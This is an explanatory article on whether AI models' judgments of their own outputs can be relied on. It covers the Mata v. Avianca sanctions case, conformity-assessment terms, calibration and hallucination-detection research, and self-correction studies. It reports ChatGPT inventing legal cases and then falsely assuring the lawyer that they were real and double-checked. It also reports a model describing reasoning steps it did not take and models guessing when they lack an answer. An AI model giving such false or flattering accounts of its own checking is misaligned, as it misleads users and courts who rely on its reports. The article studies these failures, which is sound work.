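# Whether generative AI models can self-certify the accuracy, legality and ethics of their outputs

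## What it means for a model to certify its own output

A generative AI model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, produces new text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Someone who doubts an output can ask the model whether it is accurate, legal and ethical, and the model will usually give a verdict. Self-certification is the idea that other people could rely on that verdict, as a buyer relies on a safety mark or a court relies on a lawyer's signature. Whether people can rely on it depends partly on how often it is right and partly on who is accountable when it is wrong.

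### Mata v. Avianca

A New York injury suit accidentally tested the idea in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents to support the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what followed.

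Schwartz typed prompts such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT returned names, citations and summaries of decisions that no court had issued. The main one was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor Castel could find the cases, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that Varghese was not a ruling of that court.

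At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and the reply was yes. When he asked for the source, he got an apology and a statement that the case did "indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and the reply was that they were real too. Varghese and five of the other decisions in the brief did not exist.

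Schwartz changed his account of when he asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. His affidavit of 25 May suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before he gave the cases to the court. In his declaration of 6 June, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reprints, he said he asked after Castel's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was invented. Castel took the shifting accounts as a sign of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. Schwartz also testified that he had looked for Varghese elsewhere, failed to find it and kept quiet. Mata is therefore good evidence that a model can generate false assurances about cases it invented, but much weaker evidence that those assurances fooled Schwartz.

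### Why a verdict is more text

A language model, the kind of generative model that writes text, learns from data rather than following rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers train it on very large amounts of data, and after each mistake the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model. Given a request, the finished model computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

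A model answers "is that true?" by the same procedure. Its earlier answer is now part of the text, and its verdict continues that text. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) called the phrase "Upon double-checking" the worst thing in the Schwartz exchange. ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and had no means of doing so. Willison guessed that the training data contained many conversations in which a person who is asked "are you sure?" answers "yes, I double-checked". A model connected to a legal database can run a real search, but its statement about the search is then only as reliable as the search result.

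It is possible to push "just more text" too far. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at that company looked inside their model Claude while it wrote a rhyming couplet, and found that it had settled on a rhyme before starting the second line. There is a good deal of computation behind each word, and a verdict could draw on it. The trouble is that it need not. The same researchers had Claude add 36 and 59. Internally, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, Claude produced the schoolbook method of carrying the one. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, its text sometimes reported a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. (Their method captures only a fraction of what goes on inside the model, so a missing trace is not quite proof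 that nothing was there.)

Other evidence on whether models have special access to their own workings is mixed, according to the review in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests the first had information the second lacked. In another, models' stated judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that one popular family of tests does not establish access to anything beyond the input. Even a correct self-report is weak evidence of such access, because a model may accurately describe itself as "a transformer-based language model", an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by repeating what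 it learned in training without inspecting itself.

There is still a respectable reason to hope that models judge better than they write. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. They point out that writing a valid answer is in a sense harder than recognising one, because the writer has to avoid every invalid alternative. They turn a model into a judge by a simple rule: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then test this judge on an even mix of valid texts and random errors, and prove that

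error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| is the number of plausible but wrong ones, so the fraction is small when wrong texts far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch in the model's probabilities that the authors expect to be small after the first stage of training. When both terms are small, the judge errs at most about half as often as the writer.

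The proof by Kalai and colleagues supports self-review less than it seems to, because it uses random errors, whereas a model reviewing its own work meets the errors it was inclined to make. The judge in the proof approves any output that the model finds likely enough to clear a threshold, including errors. Kalai and colleagues stress that the same statistical causes produce mistakes in both generating and judging. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, they expect a model fresh from the first stage of training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern to learn. A judge with the same training has no pattern to use either. The honest response is to abstain by saying "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

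### The parts of a certificate

Three parties have a stake in what a model produces. The provider is the company that develops a model or AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. The user is the person who asks for an output and relies on it, as Schwartz did in Mata. His law firm comes closest to a deployer, although he chose the tool himself.

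A certificate has four parts: a claim, a standard, evidence, and a party who is accountable if the claim is false. ChatGPT's reply about Varghese made a claim, that the case was real, and had a standard, because everyone understands what it takes for a court decision to be real. But it gave no evidence, only the names of two databases that ChatGPT had not searched, and no one was accountable if the claim was false.

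By signing the brief, LoDuca certified under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments had a proper basis in law, to the best of his knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry. He had read none of the cases, so he had no better evidence than ChatGPT did. But his certificate had the fourth part, because Castel could sanction him for it.

The best evidence for an answer is a witness, which is extra evidence delivered with the answer that lets a separate, simpler checker confirm it. A case citation works a little like a witness because anyone can look it up, but the lookup can mislead. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* recalls that after Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his order, Westlaw and Lexis both carried its full text for a few days, with links from its citations to other fake cases. A search during those days might have "confirmed" the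 case, so the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided it was a more reliable source.

Industry has its own vocabulary for all this. ISO/IEC (2020), the two international standards bodies that publish jointly in this field, define conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils stated requirements. In product law those requirements are legal ones. The definitions turn on who does the assessing:

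- A first-party assessment is the work of the person or organisation that provides the thing, or that is itself the thing under assessment.
- A second-party assessment is the work of someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser.
- A third-party assessment is the work of someone independent of the provider and without a user's interest.

ISO and IEC reserve "certification" for third parties and call a first party's statement a "declaration", so self-certification is a contradiction in their terms. Ordinary usage is looser. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17050-1:2010 Conformity assessment. Supplier's declaration of conformity. General requirements* (2010), a British catalogue entry for the standard on such declarations, says manufacturers can "self-certify" a product instead of sending it to a laboratory. The European Union's AI Act also lets makers assess many high-risk systems themselves.

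A supplier who makes a declaration takes responsibility for it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* requires the document to name its issuer, list the requirements and carry a signature. The supplier may cite other people's test results, but this does not reduce the supplier's responsibility in any way (ISO/IEC, 2010). A declaration does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee, which has to come from a contract, a statute or a rule like Rule 11. The terms of these guarantees differ. A claimant must show that someone failed to take due care under fault liability, but not under strict liability.

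A model is neither a person nor an organisation, so its opinion of its own work does not fit even the first-party definition until someone adopts it. Self-evaluation is a model's judgment of its own output that binds no one, while self-certification is a model's statement that its output meets a stated standard, offered as something others may rely on. ChatGPT's "yes" was self-evaluation, but according to his first account, Schwartz treated it as self-certification. If a provider promised its customers that every answer labelled "verified" was accurate, the label would be the provider's declaration, no matter which software attached it.

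Adding a second model does not by itself make the check independent. ISO/IEC count an outside body as first-party if the provider controls it, and a checking model that the provider runs is in the same position. Formal independence also does not guarantee that the checker will catch different errors. An independent auditor who checked a model's answers with a copy of the same model would still tend to miss what the model misses.

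### How much a pass is worth

A check can fail in two ways. It can approve a faulty output (a false pass) or reject a sound one (a false alarm). Both errors matter, as does the number of faulty outputs before the check.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones. It approves 20 wrong answers and 810 sound ones, so 2 of every 83 approved answers are wrong. Now suppose the checker shares the writer's blind spots and catches only 40%. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any check:

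| Wrong answers before the check | Share of them caught | Wrong answers approved | Sound answers approved | Wrong share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% (2 of 83) |
| 100 of 1,000 | 40% | 60 | 810 | 6.9% (6 of 87) |
| 300 of 1,000 | 80% | 60 | 630 | 8.7% (2 of 23) |

The weaker check still helps, since without it 10% of the answers would be wrong. But an answer it approves is almost three times as likely to be wrong as one the better check approves, and a user who sees only the word "approved" cannot tell which check was used. The last row applies the better check to harder questions. Its approved answers are now more likely to be wrong than those the weaker check approved on easy questions, so the catch rate alone is a poor guide to how far to trust an approval.

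With w for the share of answers that are wrong, c for the share of those that the check catches and f for its false-alarm rate, the wrong share of approved answers is

w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

If c equals f, this equals w. A check that rejects good and bad answers at the same rate gives the user no information. The simplest example is a check that approves everything. False alarms are also a problem. In the first row, 90 of the 170 answers the check rejects were fine.

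Many checks give a score, often a percentage of confidence, instead of a yes or no. Two common ways to grade them are calibration and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. For example, 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be right. AUROC is the chance that a check scores a random good output above a random bad one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If ties count as half, the yes-or-no check that catches 80% has an AUROC of 0.85, and the one that catches 40% has 0.65.

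A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If 10% of its answers are wrong and it marks every answer "90% sure", its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so the scores don't help a user tell which answers to doubt. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but the 98% is misleading because every answer with that score is wrong. Self-certification needs scores that separate right answers from wrong ones and match how often the answers are right.

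### Accuracy, legality and ethics

This arithmetic works only if someone can sort the outputs into right and wrong. Sorting them for accuracy takes facts. For example, the Eleventh Circuit's clerk could check the court's records to see whether it decided Varghese.

Judging whether an output is legal requires knowing the facts and the jurisdiction. A paragraph accusing a named person of fraud may be lawful to publish in one country but not in another, and its legality can also depend on whether the accusation is true. A model can also be wrong about which law applies. When Schwartz first asked about the time limit, ChatGPT's reply included the advice that the answer "depends on the laws of the country" where the lawsuit is filed, but Castel noted that courts have generally read the Montreal Convention as aiming for uniform time limits across the countries that signed it.

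Certifying that an output is ethical requires a standard, and people may disagree on that standard even when they agree on the facts and the law. For example, an airline might have a model draft a letter urging an injured passenger to accept a small settlement before the time limit runs out. The letter could be lawful and every sentence in it true. Some people would call it fair dealing between adults, others would call it taking advantage of someone who is hurt and has no lawyer, and no official record would settle the disagreement. A provider can write its own code and declare that the letter complies, since ISO/IEC defines a requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated. But that declaration would only be about the code, so a passenger who thinks the code is wrong would have no reason to be reassured by it.

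## Whether models know when they are wrong

To certify its own accuracy, a model needs a score that drops when its answer is wrong. Researchers have looked for one in the probabilities the model assigns to its words, its own judgment of its answer, the agreement between repeated answers, and the network's internal activity. All of these carry some information about errors, but they work worst on errors the model makes confidently.

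Suppose someone asks a model in what year a small-town bridge opened, and the reply is 1931.

### Token probabilities

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to each token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, as it wrote the answer. If the answer consists of the tokens "19" and "31", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.45. Long answers would nearly always score lower than short ones this way, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. In this example, that gives a typical probability of 0.67 per token.

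The probability a model assigns to its answer measures how likely the wording was, which is only loosely connected to whether the claim is true. A model may split its probability between "1931" and "It opened in 1931" and so look unsure of a fact it has learned well. A popular misconception scores high because the training data repeats it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that when a model always writes its most probable answer, no alternative can score higher by the same probabilities. A low score can warn of a possible error, but it gives the model no reason to prefer a different answer.

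Kumaran and colleagues tested how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones in Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model whose weights Google has published. On 7,227 quiz questions, the probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model should be calibrated after the first stage of training, meaning that its probabilities for whole texts should roughly match reality. If scaling all the high probabilities up or down improved the fit to the training data, training would already have done it. Later training can undo this calibration, and perhaps should. A model that spreads its probabilities across someone's possible birthdays will sometimes write a wrong one, whereas a good assistant would admit that it doesn't know.

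### Verdicts and percentages

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model a question and the answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". This avoids the problem of wording, since "1931" and "It opened in 1931" both lead to the same question, whether the answer is true. But a model that has learned a falsehood will tend to label it true.

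Kumaran and colleagues tested more directly whether Gemma knew when it was wrong. The model answered each quiz question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N). They then asked for a second answer.

Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. It then approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About 18% of the answers it approved were therefore wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its answers, so its approval added very little evidence that an answer was right. Rejection was much stronger evidence that an answer was wrong, because about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected only about 9% of its answers.

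Gemma was better at detecting errors it had not made. Kumaran and colleagues measured this with d′, which describes how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones (0 means not at all). Gemma's d′ was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 when the researchers substituted plausible wrong answers and 5.08 when the substitutes were unrelated to the question. One likely reason is that a model's own errors fall on the questions where its knowledge is weakest. The result supports the earlier worry about the proof by Kalai and colleagues, in which the judge only has to detect random errors.

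Asking the model for a percentage is the most convenient method for a user because it needs only a chat window. The model generates the number from the question, its answer and the request, just as it generates any other text. Gemma's percentages predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.74, slightly below that of its token probabilities. But the percentages were better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and success rate of 0.13, against 0.20 for the token probabilities.

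The model's stated confidence carried information that its token probabilities did not. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the token probabilities predicted which ones it would later reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while the stated confidence did much better (0.74). Kumaran and colleagues compare the difference to recall and recognition in human memory. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The model seems to do something similar once it has a complete answer to read back.

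When models misjudge their own accuracy, they are usually overconfident. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025. They also give an extreme example to show that a well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that gets every answer wrong and attaches 0% confidence to each has a calibration error of zero.

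### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to compare several of the model's answers to the same question, without asking the model about them. The answers can differ because models usually pick tokens with some randomness. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, SelfCheckGPT, from 2023. The assumption is that a fact the model has learned will recur, while an invention will vary across answers.

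Comparing the answers word for word would count "1931" and "It opened in 1931" as a disagreement. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 through semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning. A language model first sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The next step is to compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. In a simple version that counts answers, with pᵢ for the share in group i, it is

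H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose that ten answers about the bridge fall into three meanings: six give 1931, three give 1934 and one gives 1913. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Ten different years would give an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30 nats. Ten answers of 1931 would give 0, even if the bridge opened in 1934. Farquhar and colleagues aimed their method at arbitrary errors that change from draw to draw, and did not expect it to catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The method can also raise false alarms, because a model asked to name a river in France might give ten different rivers and be right each time.

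Kalai and colleagues tested a cheap form of the idea on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered the 4,326 factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system gave the first answer if they did and "I don't know" if they didn't. Kalai and colleagues report the share of right answers and a net score of right minus wrong, so the wrong answers follow by subtraction:

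| Model | Right and wrong, no check | Right and wrong, with check | Wrong share of answers given, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 28% | 61% and 9% | 28%, then 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 44% | 42% and 14% | 47%, then 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 47% | 36% and 15% | 49%, then 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 30% | 34% and 20% | 45%, then 37% |

The check takes only one extra answer and a comparison, but it removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models. For Claude Opus 4.5 it removed only a third, perhaps because the model had already declined a third of the questions and had fewer unreliable answers left to catch. The check also removed some right answers from every model, and between an eighth and well over a third of the answers that passed were still wrong. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, so these error rates don't apply to everyday questions,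 but they show that two matching answers are weak evidence of accuracy when the question is hard.

### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from the numbers inside a network, called activations. Karbasi and colleagues describe an early example by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained a classifier on a model's activations for sentences marked as correct or incorrect. The classifier clearly outperformed methods based on the probabilities of the text.

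Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma's activations at the line break after the answer, when the model had processed the question and answer but had not yet received a request to check the answer. These activations predicted whether Gemma would later approve the answer, with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of outward signs, including stated confidence, reached 0.908.

The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not how well it detected wrong answers. Gemma approved 68% of its own errors, so even a perfect prediction of its verdict would pass those same errors. When the researchers instead used the activations to predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would manage to correct, the AUROC was 0.614, based on 856 cases in which Gemma had changed a wrong answer. This result is still interesting because stated confidence and the other outward signs did no better than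 chance, but it is far too weak to certify anything.

To test whether the model uses this signal, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer in the checking prompt, which cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Erasing the line break's activations had no effect by itself, because the last token of the answer carried much the same information. The main results also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. So these models do some self-monitoring that the text they write only partly reflects.

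Probes also require access to the network's internal activations, which only the provider has for most commercial models. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a percentage confidence, but a user would have to rely on the provider's report of what a probe found.

### Why guessing pays

All these signals depend on what the model has learned, so they don't help with birthdays that never appear in the training data. The model's judgment of whether such a date is correct is close to chance, so the inequality by Kalai and colleagues puts the lower bound on its error rate when writing one close to 100%, unless it abstains.

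The theory of one-off facts does not explain invented references, like the fake cases in Mata. Published works tend to be mentioned several times, on personal pages, in catalogues and in other people's papers, so the theory would predict few errors about them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, some hallucinations come from how the model stores information and not from gaps in the data.

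Neither explanation accounts for why models answer when they could abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. The clearest illustration is a pair of OpenAI models on SimpleQA, whose results Kalai and colleagues published in 2025:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. Of the answers each model gave, 76% were wrong for o4-mini and 54% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick the one that misleads users more often. Most developers do choose models by accuracy, or at least advertise them that way. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that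 credit was minimal.

The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer, and choose the penalty according to how sure the model ought to be before it answers. If it should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect

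p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so declining, at 0 points, is the better choice whenever confidence falls short of t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% gives 3 and a threshold of 90% gives 9. Ordinary accuracy has a penalty of 0, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making.

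With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51. With a penalty of 3, they would score −56 and −201. The more careful model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, now ranks higher, as it should. But a program that declined every question would score zero and beat both, so even GPT-5-thinking-mini was answering far too often.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that the model can adjust to it. When they reran the comparison in this form, with instructions that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini's refusals fell from 63% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. One line of instructions changed how readily the model guessed, though its knowledge was the same, so an answer is hard to interpret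 without knowing what the model was told about mistakes.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer helped the four leading models too. With a penalty of 1 in the question, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, Kalai and colleagues found that all four models scored below zero unless they also used the two-answer check. Without that check, the models still misjudged when to decline to answer, even with the penalty stated.

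### What a detector can learn from examples

Better grading might make models more willing to admit doubt, but someone still has to know which answers are wrong. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this requirement matters even in principle. Their mathematical model has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and a detector that does not know which world is real. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After every step, it guesses whether the language model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point onwards.

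Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector can recognize a model's false statements only if it could also work out, from true statements alone, which world on a list of possible worlds is the real one. Learning theorists have studied this second task since the 1960s, and it is impossible for most such lists.

A toy example shows why a detector can fail to determine whether a language model hallucinates. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and either all of them are true or only those up to some limit are. The model produces every number, so it hallucinates only if there is a limit. Suppose the detector has been shown only the numbers from 1 to 50, all true, over and over. It must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates, or it would fail if the limit is 50. Then 51 appears as another true number, which rules out a limit of 50, and the detector has to start again. If there is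 no limit, this can go on forever, and the detector never settles on the right answer.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every list of worlds their theory covers when the detector gets labelled examples of both true and false statements. If there is a limit of 50, the examples will eventually include 51, labelled false. The detector can assume that the model is sound until it finds a known falsehood among the model's outputs, then permanently change its verdict.

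The theory assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no mistakes, and that the detector has unlimited computing power and time. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these assumptions strengthen the negative result, since messier conditions would only make detection harder. But they also weaken the positive result, because "sooner or later" could mean after more labels than any group of experts could supply. The theorem is also about whether a model hallucinates at all, and nobody needs a detector to establish that for current chatbots. Users want to know whether the answer to a particular question is hallucinated, but the theory doesn't include questions.

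The impossibility result has limits too. It rules out a detector that is guaranteed to become accurate eventually in every world on the list, but not one that catches 80% of errors on ordinary questions. It also assumes that the detector learns about truth only from true examples, but a good reference source can also show what is false. Any decision missing from a court's complete register is one that the court did not issue, so the Eleventh Circuit's clerk could determine whether Varghese was real.

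### Where models stand in late 2026

The most useful current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The model has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades the answers as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

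The results include a "hallucination rate", and the name is misleading. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right:

incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate therefore measures how often a model that lacks the full answer gives a wrong one instead of declining, not the share of all answers that are wrong. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, as with a penalty of 1 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of all questions incorrectly.

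Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, keeps the formula but drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the new total as 3,000 questions. Most models get lower net scores as a result. The hallucination rate should have changed less, since it excludes questions that a model gets right. The lowest rate is now 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, down from 17% on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. This is a large improvement in a short time, even allowing for the change of questions.

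Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes the model as hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions. By the formula, this is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, so it does not mean that one answer in 24 is wrong. Voss adds that the rate is the lowest among models with at least 45% accuracy. A model with exactly 45% accuracy and that rate would get 2.3% of all questions wrong, and would decline the remaining 52.7% or get them partly right. About 5% of its fully right and fully wrong answers would be wrong, and that share would be lower if its accuracy were higher.

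Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on net score, has a very different profile. Artificial Analysis lists it with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. It has the highest accuracy on the list, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually guesses. Of its fully right and fully wrong answers, about 13% were wrong. It is the better choice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, while Gemini 4 Carbon is better for someone who wants to rely on each answer without checking it, although it may often decline to answer.

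A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model knows when it is wrong, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis ranked a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first on another, earlier leaderboard, with a hallucination rate of 1%.

AA-Omniscience puts each question to a model only once, so it cannot show whether the model would repeat its answer. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main pieces of misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But some gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful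 of cases, chatbots gave inconsistent answers. Repeating a question would expose answers that change from day to day, but not an outdated policy if the model has learned only the old version, because its answers would all agree and the semantic entropy would be zero.

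## Asking a model to review its own work

A confidence score can warn that an answer may be wrong, but it leaves the answer unchanged. Self-review goes further, because the model reads its answer again and may replace it. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes a critique of the answer.
3. It gives a verdict on whether the answer is correct.
4. If the verdict is no, it revises the answer and goes back to the critique.

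The loop of review and revision ends when the model approves an answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information, such as search results, test results or a hint from someone who knows the answer. A user who sees only the final answer and the word "approved" is relying on the model to have both judged and revised its answers correctly.

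### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

To correct itself reliably, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and replace it with something right. Doing one of these well does not guarantee the others. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Li took the problems that each model got wrong and ran separate tests of detection and correction:

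| Model | Wrong answers | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Errors corrected with a hint about location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |

In Li's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 82% of its errors but corrected only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% and corrected 29%. A model can correct an error without detecting it because a request to check a solution often makes it work through the problem again, and the second attempt may be right. Li tested only wrong solutions, so the detection rates favor models that tend to reject solutions, and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

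Each model received hints from its own attempt to locate its error. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku corrected far fewer errors with these hints than without them. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 errors with them and 5 without, and 30 errors are too few to show whether the hints helped or hurt it.

A wrong location does damage if the model keeps everything that came before it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models write their reasoning one step at a time, name the first faulty step and start again from just before it. One problem asked Qwen 2.5 32B for the distance between two parallel lines. The mistake was in step 3, but the model blamed step 4, kept step 3 and got another wrong answer. On the next round it blamed step 3 and reached the right answer. Across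 eight models, a restart that discarded the first error was on average 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one that kept it. (Three Claude models decided where the first error was, so the figure depends on their judgement.)

### What revision repairs and what it breaks

According to a summary by Samanta and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models had trouble verifying their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision often made their results worse. Some of the gains that other researchers had reported probably came from making a second attempt, which sometimes succeeds even if the model has not identified its mistake.

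In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) answer questions and then revise their answers. The questions came from the math benchmark GSM8K and two yes-or-no benchmarks, BoolQ for reading comprehension and Corr2Cause for causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. It did the most harm on BoolQ, where 20 of 28 models got worse.

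Net accuracy hides how many answers changed in each direction, so Zhang counted both:

| Model and benchmark | Right at first | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | 230 of 1,319 (17%) | 44 (19%) | 381 (35%) | 567 (43%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ | 2,921 of 3,270 (89%) | 159 (5%) | 122 (35%) | 2,884 (88%) |

Both models repaired 35% of their errors, and the larger one broke a much smaller share of its right answers. Revision still hurt the larger model, because it had few errors to repair and many right answers to lose. With a for the initial accuracy, r for the share of wrong answers repaired and b for the share of right answers broken, the change in accuracy is

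(1 − a)r − ab

Revision lowers accuracy whenever a, the share of answers that were right at first, is above r/(r + b), where r is the share of wrong answers the model repairs and b is the share of right answers it breaks. For Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ the limit is about 87%, and the model started at 89%. The more accurate a model is to begin with, the fewer right answers it can break before revision does harm. If a model is right 98% of the time and repairs 35% of its errors, revision does harm once it breaks more than one right answer in 140.

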